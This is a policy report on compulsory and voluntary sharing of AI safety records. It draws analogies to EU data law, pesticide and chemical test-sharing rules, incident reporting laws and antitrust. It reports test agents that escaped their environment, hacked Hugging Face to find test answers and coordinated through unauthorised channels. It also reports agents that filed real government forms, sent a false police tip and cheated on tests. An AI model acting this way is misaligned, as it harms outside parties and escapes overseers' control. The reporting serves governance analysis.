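Businesses in the EU already have some of these rights. Since September 2025, the Data Act has required providers of cloud services, including cloud software, to help customers switch. After a notice period of at most two months, a provider must normally complete the transfer within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, it may not charge for switching. Many of the same duties apply when a customer wants to use two services side by side, which could help a retailer that adds an independent monitor.

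A cloud-based refund agent probably counts as such a service. The data a customer can take include its inputs, the service's outputs, and related data generated by its use of the service. That should cover the shopper's complaint, the proposed refund and the clerk's refusal. The provider's trade secrets are excluded, so the provider might withhold the agent's reasoning or its monitor's scores. Services built mainly to one customer's specifications are exempt from several of the duties, which may matter because many companies have agents customised.

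Another part of the Act is closer to open banking. It lets users of connected products, such as cars and machines, send the product's data to a company of their choice, continuously where feasible. The EU's designated gatekeepers are not allowed to receive data this way, which prevents the largest platforms from using the right to extend their lead. The right does not cover an agent that is only software, because such an agent is not a connected product.

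For agents, the Act mostly lets customers take their data with them when they leave a provider. It sets no common format for trajectories, so the new provider might receive files that are readable but hard to use. The switching rules also don't require a provider to record why a person refused an action, or to keep old logs. If a provider deletes its logs after 30 days, a retailer that leaves after three years will take only the last month of refund records. A portability rule written for agents would have to specify which decisions a provider must record and how long it must keep them.

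## Paid compulsory sharing of chemical safety tests

US pesticide law and EU chemicals law both compel companies to let rivals rely on their safety tests, but they make the rivals pay. If rivals could use the results for free, companies might pay for fewer tests, whereas bank transactions exist whether or not anyone shares them.

### How US pesticide law shares tests

To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and supply data on its effects on health and the environment. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) lets a later applicant rely on data that the EPA already holds. Unlike a company that sues over a refusal to share, the applicant doesn't have to prove that the data are indispensable. The EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* describes three levels of protection for data.

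| Protection | How long it lasts | What a rival needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | Ten years from the first registration of a new active ingredient | The owner's written permission |
| Paid use | Until 15 years after the owner submitted the data | An offer to pay the owner |
| None | From then on | Neither |

The two periods start at different times. If a company submits a study in 2020 and the EPA registers the pesticide in 2022, the company has exclusive use until 2032. Rivals can then pay to rely on the study until 2035, and after that they can rely on it for free. A study that the company submits later, only to keep its registration, usually has no exclusive period, so rivals can rely on it at once if they offer to pay.

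A rival can cite the study's data without seeing the study, and the EPA consults its own copy. If the rival and the study's owner cannot agree on a price within 90 days, either can ask for binding arbitration. Meanwhile, the EPA can register the rival's product. A rival that refuses to take part in arbitration loses its registration, and an owner that refuses loses its right to payment.

An earlier version of the scheme, from 1972, exempted trade secrets, and companies argued in court that basic safety data were trade secrets. The EPA also had to settle disputes over price but lacked the expertise. New registrations "ground to a virtual halt", according to a Senate report quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co* (1985). In 1978, Congress removed the exemption for safety data and gave the pricing disputes to arbitrators, a compromise that large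 manufacturers had worked out with groups representing later applicants. A law on AI oversight data could fail in the same way if it exempted every record that a developer called a trade secret.

### Monsanto's data and the government's promises

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the safety data it gave the EPA. It challenged the 1978 rules under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A lower court blocked the rules, agreeing that they gave competitors a free ride.

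In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the data could be property. Missouri law protected trade secrets, and their owners could transfer them much like physical possessions. The Court also relied on the old idea that property includes the products of a person's "labour and invention".

But using someone's property is not always a taking. The outcome depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data.

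| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law had promised | Could sharing be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No explicit promise of confidentiality or exclusive use | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose trade secrets, or use them for a rival without consent | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | Exclusive use for ten years, then paid use, with public disclosure of much safety data possible at any time | No |

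For data from the middle period, Monsanto would still have to show that they were trade secrets, that it had labelled them as such, and that arbitration had not made up for their lost value. Even then, it could claim money from the government but could not stop the sharing. The Court also rejected the argument that the scheme's purpose was private because rivals were the most direct beneficiaries.

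In a separate case, *Union Carbide*, thirteen large pesticide companies challenged the arbitration system, arguing that the Constitution reserved such disputes for judges with life tenure. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because Congress had created the right to payment as part of a public safety programme that companies joined voluntarily. The Court did not decide whether the law was too vague about how arbitrators should set the price. That vagueness may also discourage small companies from entering a market, because they cannot predict what the data will cost.

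### Past and future AI records

These cases suggest that Congress would face less legal risk if it required AI companies to share future records rather than past ones. If a law set out the terms in advance, a developer could not reasonably expect to keep later records to itself. Payment from rivals would reduce the risk further, because a company that receives just compensation has no takings claim.

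Past records are a harder case. The government has made no general promise that companies may keep their agents' logs secret, so the logs resemble Monsanto's data from before 1972. But Monsanto had voluntarily given those data to a regulator in a long-regulated industry. An AI company that has never given its logs to anyone has more reason to expect them to stay private.

Aviation's reporting systems depend on promises of confidentiality, and an AI version probably would too. If a government host promised that rivals would never see a company's reports and Congress later gave them access, the company would have an argument much like Monsanto's about the data it submitted from 1972 to 1978. So the host would need to say at the start who could use the reports, for what purpose and after how long.

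Advance notice may not be enough, however, because the Court described Monsanto's submission as part of an exchange in which the company gave up some control of its data and gained the right to sell a hazardous product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply this reasoning to raisin growers, who had to give the government up to 47% of their crop to sell the rest. It held that selling ordinary produce was not a special benefit that the government could exchange for property. No federal law requires a licence to sell an AI agent, so a developer could argue that it resembled the raisin growers more than Monsanto. The government could reply that the growers lost their raisins, while a developer that shares its logs keeps a copy.

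A product's danger does not always justify forcing its maker to disclose trade secrets. In *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that allowed the state to publish the ingredients of each tobacco brand. According to a summary by the legal database Tobacco Control Laws, the state had offered the companies no substantial benefit in return, and the law was poorly tailored to protecting health. Texas required similar lists but did not publish those that were trade secrets, and the companies never challenged its law. Requiring confidential reports to a regulator is therefore likely to be legally safer than requiring companies to publish their logs or give them to rivals.

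xAI is now testing these limits in court. It has challenged a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's description of its own too general. On 18 November, xAI asked an appeals court to reverse the decision, and the court had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

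AB 2013 also covers models released since 2022, long before it took effect. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) considers this the weaker part of California's case, because companies cannot go back and choose not to offer those models. It also argues that companies can more easily claim specific details as trade secrets than general summaries. Full agent logs contain far more detail than AB 2013 requires, so a duty to share them would probably face a stronger challenge. But the public interest in sharing them would also be stronger if the records could prevent serious accidents.

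### Animal tests under EU chemicals law

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. Companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year must generally register it with the European Chemicals Agency. A newcomer must first ask the agency whether another company has already registered the substance. If so, the newcomer must request any existing tests on vertebrate animals that it needs, and it may not repeat them. This rule protects animals and saves money. The newcomer may also request studies that did not use vertebrates.

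Both sides must make every effort to agree on a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory share of the cost. If they fail, the agency can let the newcomer rely on the studies, but it does not set the price. An owner that supplies the full study report can claim an equal share of the cost in a national court. Twelve years after a company submits its study summaries, others can use them for registration without paying.

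Companies can disagree about the value of an old study or how much of the owner's administrative costs a newcomer should cover. Rules adopted in 2016 require companies to itemise their costs and separate testing from administration. A newcomer pays only for the information it needs for its own registration. If the companies cannot agree on how to divide the costs, they pay equal shares.

In its 2013 review of REACH, the European Commission concluded that the law's impact on small and medium-sized companies needed to be reduced, and it lowered their registration fees that year. This conclusion covered REACH's burdens as a whole, so it does not show how much of the burden came from the price of shared tests.

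### Dividing the cost of a €1 million test

Suppose a product needs a €1 million safety test before anyone can sell it. A large company would keep 80% of sales if two rivals entered the market, a medium-sized one with 15% and a small one with 5%. Total profit in the market is €4 million before the cost of the test. For simplicity, assume that the rivals take customers from the large company without lowering prices.

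| Rule | Large company's profit after the test | Medium-sized company's profit | Small company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | €3 million | Stays out | Stays out |
| Free sharing | €2.2 million | €600,000 | €200,000 |
| Equal shares | €2.9 million | €100,000 | Stays out |
| Shares by sales | €2.4 million | €450,000 | €150,000 |

Dividing the cost equally can exclude the companies that sharing is supposed to help. The small company would have to pay €333,000 to earn €200,000, so it stays out, and the other two then pay €500,000 each. If the companies divide the cost in proportion to sales, the small company pays only €50,000 and can enter.

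Now suppose the whole market is worth only €1.1 million. With free sharing, the large company would spend €1 million on the test and earn €880,000, so it would not run the test and nobody could sell the product. With payment by sales, it would pay €800,000 and keep a profit of €80,000. More generally, if the test costs *C*, the market is worth *M* and the company has a share *s* of sales, its profit is

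*sM* − *sC* = *s*(*M* − *C*).

This is positive whenever *M* is greater than *C*, which is also when a company with no rivals would find the test worthwhile. Paying by sales therefore reduces the large company's profit without making it abandon a worthwhile test.

The result changes if tests often fail. Suppose half of all products fail their test, so the large company spends €2 million for each product it can sell. If rivals pay 20% of the cost of only the successful test, they contribute €200,000. The large company then needs a market worth €2.25 million to break even, compared with €2 million if it had no rivals. Some worthwhile products would therefore never be tested. The law could make rivals pay part of the cost of failures, or give the first company a period of exclusive use, as FIFRA does. Monsanto marketed only one in 10,000 chemicals it tested, although it could presumably reject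 many of them cheaply.

Basing payments on sales also has practical drawbacks. Companies may not want to reveal their sales to competitors, so a neutral accountant might have to calculate each company's share. Competition would probably also lower prices, which would help customers but leave the first company with less profit to pay for tests.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A pesticide company can benefit from a rival's study without reading it, because the EPA only needs to know that the study exists and covers the new product. An AI company needs at least a description of a rival's near miss to learn how to prevent the next one. Compulsory sharing would therefore reveal more about an AI company's methods than FIFRA's citation system reveals about a pesticide company's.

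A chemical test also has an identifiable cost, whereas agent logs are a by-product of running the agent. Compulsory sharing might lead companies to log less detail, but its main effect would probably be to discourage them from investigating failures. Suppose that investigating a failure costs £20,000, saves the company £15,000 in future accidents and gives it an advantage over rivals worth £10,000. The company would gain £5,000 by investigating if it could keep the result private, but would lose £5,000 if it had to share the result and lost the whole advantage. A payment of slightly more than £5,000 from the recipients would make the investigation worthwhile again. If the investigation saved the company £30,000 in accidents, the company would investigate without any payment.

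The payment should cover the work of investigating and de-identifying a failure. If companies were rewarded for each incident, those with careless agents would earn more. Chemical regulators avoid this problem by specifying which tests they need, but nobody can specify an unexpected failure in advance. FIFRA's rules would better suit planned studies, such as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, which had a clear design and a measurable cost.

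Finally, a ten-year-old study of a chemical can still be accurate because the chemical stays the same, whereas an AI developer may replace its model within months. Ten years of exclusive use could easily outlast a record's value, and even in one year, other companies could repeat an accident because they lacked the record of it.

FIFRA offers a partial answer because it treats public knowledge of a danger separately from a rival's right to use the data. As *Monsanto* explains, the EPA can disclose much of a company's safety data to the public even during the period of exclusive use, though not to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. An AI law could similarly require a company to issue a short warning immediately and for free, but let it charge for a carefully labelled set of test cases. The retailer's warning might say that agents can misread "48.0" as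 480. Other companies could check their agents that day and pay later for the full set of cases if they wanted it.

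## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach and AI incident reporting laws

Several governments have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, and these reports could give other companies the early warnings they need. A breach in July 2026 was the first major test of these laws.

### The breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and login credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company had reported the breach to law enforcement but did not know which model the agent ran on.

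Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. According to OpenAI (2026), it had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The test environment was meant to keep them off the open internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, although nobody had told them to attack another company.

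METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the breach, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

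### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Who learned something | What they learned | Why they learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent was leaving messages for others and reaching the internet without permission | The team noticed it |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff | Agents had caused an outage in an internal service | The service had stopped working |
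| By 16 July | Hugging Face, then the public | An unknown agent had broken in | Hugging Face detected it and chose to publish |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Its models were responsible | A security alert the day before had led to an investigation |
| 21 July | Hugging Face and the public | OpenAI's role | OpenAI told them, under no clear legal duty |
| 26 August | Other developers and the public | How the agents had behaved, and some of the reasons | OpenAI and METR published reports voluntarily |

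OpenAI had a warning roughly eight weeks before it traced the breach to its models. But the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not realise that agents had been messaging one another, so they fixed the service and let the tests resume. Sharing records with rivals would not have corrected this failure of communication within OpenAI.

The two companies also held different parts of the record. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, and OpenAI had the agents' reasoning. Neither company could explain what had happened until OpenAI connected the log to the reasoning.

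Other developers had to wait longer. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that AI executives were publicly demanding more detail within days. OpenAI's full account came 36 days after it admitted responsibility, and it included a lesson that other companies could use without seeing any logs. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the breach. Another developer could respond by removing impossible tasks from its tests, or by giving agents an acceptable way to give up.

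Even OpenAI's short first announcement seems to have helped, by giving companies a reason to search records they already held. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) describe how developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

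### What the rules required

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report any "critical safety incident", which all three laws define identically. Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) considers whether the breach qualified. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, provided it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

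Arnold and Llerena think the breach may meet some of these conditions but probably not all of them. They also object that a company often cannot tell whether an incident shows greater risk until somebody has investigated it, and prompting an investigation is one purpose of a report. California officials said the breach did not reach the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy think tank GovAI.

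*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the state deadlines. The table lists two of the state laws alongside the EU's AI Act and the process the US government began in October.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act | US federal process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | The same | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Agent that breaks its operator's controls, or nearly does |
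| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, from 2027 | Without undue delay | "Immediately", with no legal force |
| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services | New York State | EU AI Office | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Untested until the law starts | Officials must protect business secrets | Process still in development |
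| Do other developers receive the lessons? | Only through anonymous annual summaries, from 2027 | No routine sharing | No routine sharing | Only if the company or an agency chooses to share them |

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, sets firmer deadlines. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to people, their rights or property.

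OpenAI notified the EU, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta point out that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes a breach that injured nobody and did no serious damage to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

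OpenAI sent no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It did file one about agents that took over a dormant German wiki in the spring to exchange messages, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

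The EU's main advantage over the American states may be its power to demand more information. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It had judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

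### The federal process

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state also has a law on leaks of personal data. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it under any of these rules.

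In October 2026, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. The next day, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices.

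NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an incident much more broadly than the state laws do. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or safeguards, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. The practices also cover near misses. They would not cover the £480 refund, because that agent made an ordinary mistake and respected the £100 approval limit. They also do not treat an attacker's hidden instructions as a control incident, so a flaw like EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot would fall under ordinary cybersecurity reporting.

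It is also unclear whether companies will trust the recipients. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described concerns about the independence of NIST's AI centre, whose staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Sharing between companies is at an even earlier stage, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists it among the subjects for future work.

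Bills in Congress would fill some of the gaps. H.R. 9333 would define terms such as "hazard" and "safety incident" and create a federal reporting process, which would initially be voluntary. Another bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Senators are also considering whether to require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and let the Commerce Department demand evidence of those steps.

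### Why reporting can leave a data moat intact

Even if OpenAI had sent a complete account of the breach to the governments in California, Brussels and Washington, no other developer, including Google and Anthropic, would have received it unless an official passed it on.

The industry itself treats these as separate activities. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from a body whose members include the leading developers, distinguishes between sharing information and reporting incidents. (Some developers exchange warnings directly.)

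After the breach, OpenAI's researchers reviewed the agents' reasoning and actions and used what they learned to make a monitor better at catching the same kinds of behaviour. This supports the claim that real records improve oversight, although OpenAI did not say how much the monitor improved. It also shows how a company can gain a safety advantage from its own accident. Competitors can read the published account and generate artificial versions of the failure, but they cannot test a monitor on the 70,000 real messages and files.

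Governments could reduce this advantage by turning reports into warnings or test cases. Arnold and Llerena want officials to be able to alert companies that have the same weakness and share information with other governments. They criticise state laws that restrict what officials may do with companies' assessments of their internal AI use, because a surprising discovery could then stay inside an agency in Illinois. Reports would also need more detail. Existing state laws require little more than the date and a short summary, which would not have included OpenAI's finding about unsolved tasks.

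### Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026

Anthropic's disclosures in October show how much a company may reveal when no law clearly requires it. In one case, a model had to complete a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

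Another developer could turn this short description into a test by building a practice website, making it fail, and checking whether its own agent stops or looks for the real one. The developer would not need Anthropic's full trajectory, although that might show whether the instructions had made the limits clear.

The delays were long, and most of the measurable delay came before anyone at the company noticed the problem. In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic found out in late September and told the police in early October.

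| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| From the false tip to Anthropic's discovery | Two months |
| From discovery to telling the police | One or two weeks |

A reporting deadline usually starts when a company discovers an incident, so even a 72-hour rule would have removed only the shorter delay, between discovery and reporting. Shortening the delay before discovery would require better monitoring. The same applies to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI went public a day after connecting its agents to the breach, but one of its teams had seen related behaviour in May.

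Other delays came after companies had discovered the incidents, when a reporting deadline could have helped. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a health statistics website, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked.

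Voluntary disclosure cannot show how many incidents a company missed or chose not to publish. It can also make an open company look worse than a secretive one. The Philadelphia police publicly criticized Anthropic for an event that outsiders might otherwise never have traced to the company.

### Proposals for better reporting

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations. The right-hand column applies each one to the Hugging Face breach.

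| GovAI's recommendation | Relevance to the breach |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI might have had to report the behaviour its staff saw in May |
| Include training, testing and internal use | The models were under test, and the main one was never meant for release |
| Require independent investigations of serious events | METR's access depended on OpenAI's agreement |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developers | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
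| Specify which data developers must keep | A repair in July erased the agents' first message board, though other records survived |
| Test safe harbours that encourage early, candid reports | OpenAI published findings that a claimant could use against it |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and spread the lessons | OpenAI decided which changes to make and what to tell other developers |

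The last recommendation deals most directly with the data moat, but the others affect whether there is anything worth sharing, because a government cannot share lessons from unreported near misses or deleted logs.

Wei and Heim compare nine safety-critical industries and identify seven choices in designing a reporting system, rather than proposing a single set of rules. The last column of the table below applies their framework to a system meant mainly to help other developers learn.

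| Design choice | Options | To help other developers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims; government or private bodies | Everyone who holds part of the record, reporting to a body they trust |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mainly safety, with links to security reports |
| How far the danger got | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Near misses as well as harm |
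| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for serious cases |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that investigators can ask questions |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Prompt sharing of warnings |

The hardest choice is whether to require reports of near misses. GovAI would require them, while the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, would require reports only of the most serious events and keep near-miss reports voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Aviation offers some support for the voluntary approach, although pilots who report gain protection from penalties.

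### Lawsuits, security and paperwork

Companies' strongest reason to resist incident reporting is probably the fear of lawsuits. A candid report records what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which an injured person's lawyer would also want to prove. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that the companies best able to explain AI failures are therefore the most reluctant to write them down. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, advises companies to have their lawyers help turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their legal risk. This could make each company's products safer, but no one outside the company would learn from the incidents.

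The Future Society replies that reporting can reduce legal risk, because a company that learned from others' incidents and fixed its own product has evidence that it acted reasonably. This helps a careful company more than one that ignored a warning. It does little for the first company to suffer a new kind of failure, even though that company's report is the most valuable to everyone else.

In November, the White House task force urged federal agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith (Newsroom America, *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push*, 2026). That could make companies less afraid of regulators, but it would not stop private lawsuits. A law could go further by barring claimants from using the report itself in court but letting them seek the underlying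 logs. Victims would still have access to evidence, and companies would have less reason to write vague reports.

Security is a stronger objection to publishing a report than to sending one confidentially. Details of a break-in can help attackers until the affected companies fix the weaknesses. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maker of the software its agents had exploited, and published its full account weeks later. METR's report was also useful despite some redactions. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

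Recipients may also struggle to analyse attack records safely. Hugging Face first tried to study its logs with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it had to use an open model on its own computers. A pool that distributed such records would need to give recipients suitable tools or do the analysis for them.

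Too many reports could make the useful ones harder to find. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that broad requirements could burden companies and produce information of little use. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Regulators could also face a large burden. The EU's enforcement unit had 36 people when it gained its powers, according to The Next Web. If companies sent it 10,000 near-miss reports a year and each took two hours to read, reading them would occupy about 12 people full time, not counting any investigations.

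Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the work that reporting creates. A company could send a short notice first, then a fuller report once it had contained the problem or only if officials asked for one. It could group less urgent events into periodic reports. Automatic sorting might also help, but officials would still need to check that it did not discard unfamiliar failures.

Reporting would burden small firms most. California requires only AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish risk assessments, which exempts start-ups but also many companies that build and run agents. Matias and Zhang warn that rules for the most advanced models miss dangers elsewhere. In June 2026, for example, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on ordinary devices could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Requiring small companies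 to file a short form and keep the relevant logs for a fixed period would do less harm than exempting them and losing their records. On that form, the refund company could simply report what its agent proposed, what stopped it and whether the company knows why.

### What public databases can supply

Public incident databases already collect reports without a new law. The AI Incident Database gathers accounts of harm from news stories and public submissions, and researchers have used it to classify failures and study repeated ones. According to McGregor, it helped lay the foundations of the OECD's common reporting framework. A small company could use such a database to learn which kinds of failure to test for.

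The databases contain much less information about causes. On 20 July, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) recorded the attack in an AI-generated summary that did not name the agent's developer. Nobody outside OpenAI could have identified the developer that day. Even a later entry based on public reports could not include the agents' private messages or reasoning unless OpenAI released them.

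Wei and Heim find that these databases often lack the information people need to learn from an incident, and that companies have not taken part enough. Most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society.

Public databases also cannot show how often agents fail. The OECD's count of AI incidents rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, but the data do not include the number of tasks AI systems completed. If that number had doubled over the same period, recorded incidents per task would have fallen by about a quarter.

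## Safety cooperation among AI companies and antitrust law

AI developers can also warn one another directly, without waiting for a government to relay a report. The largest American developers already do this in private. Their exchange could make most of the world's agents safer but leave smaller developers further behind. It also has to comply with antitrust law, under which agreements between competitors are suspect.

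### What the leading developers exchange

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, agreed to share information about the most serious risks from advanced AI. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum lists three kinds of information that members may share.

| Kind of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Ways to get round a model's safeguards; poisoned training data |
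| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods and the signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks; models acting autonomously |

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety purposes, such as improving monitors, testing models and preparing for incidents. They may also use it to generate artificial training data that fixes a known weakness. Each member could therefore turn a few descriptions of a new failure into thousands of training examples.

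The agreement is better suited to sharing information about attacks and dangerous capabilities than about ordinary mistakes like the £480 refund. But the Forum thinks voluntary sharing generally works better for near misses than compulsory reporting.

It reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but gives no figures. Felstead (2025) noted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of the arrangement were public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members exchange full trajectories or only short descriptions.

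Three of the members have since gone further. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). In his reported remarks, Lehane did not say what the three exchange, whether anyone else may join or whether they will publish the results. In an earlier, more open project in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and both published their findings.

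Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that the Forum's members include no start-ups or smaller companies, and that SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, is not a member either. The Forum plans to admit other leading developers, explore sharing with governments and distribute more safety tools to the rest of the industry. The small software company that built the refund agent might still not be able to join under those plans.

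### How a closed club can widen the gap

Suppose each of the six members knows of 20 failures that nobody else has found, and a small outside developer knows of five. If the members pool their knowledge, each will know of 120 failures, and the outsider will still know of five. Each member's lead over the outsider will grow from 15 failures to 115, even though the members took no action against it. If the members also published a short description of each failure, the outsider would know of 125.

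Even a closed club would benefit the public by reducing repeated accidents, though it would also add to its members' market power. The French competition authority estimates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together have more than 84% of the market, so a lesson that reaches all three reaches most agents.

Exclusion would hurt some outsiders more than others. A software company that rents a member's model would get the repaired model, but it might never hear about a fault in the kind of software it writes itself. A developer that trains its own model would get nothing. Sharing only among members could also miss some of the agents that most need repair. Grok 4.7, whose developer is outside the Forum, cheated in half of Gray Swan's test runs. Membership does not guarantee good behaviour, however, since Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Forum member Google, did worse.

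In 1945, the Supreme Court held that the Associated Press, a cooperative through which newspapers shared their reporting, had broken antitrust law by letting members obstruct applications from their local competitors. The newspapers could go on sharing news, but they could not use the cooperative to keep rivals at a disadvantage. A small AI developer could cite this case if the Forum turned it away. Under later decisions, the developer would have to show that the Forum had market power or controlled something that competitors needed, and it would struggle to prove either without knowing what the members share.

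### How US law judges exchanges between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal per se, which means they do not consider justifications for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

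Courts usually judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason, looking at what the companies exchange and how concentrated the market is. Sharing current prices is more dangerous than sharing old ones, and sharing figures for a named company is more dangerous than sharing averages. If three companies dominate a market and each knows what the others will charge next month, they can keep prices high without agreeing to.

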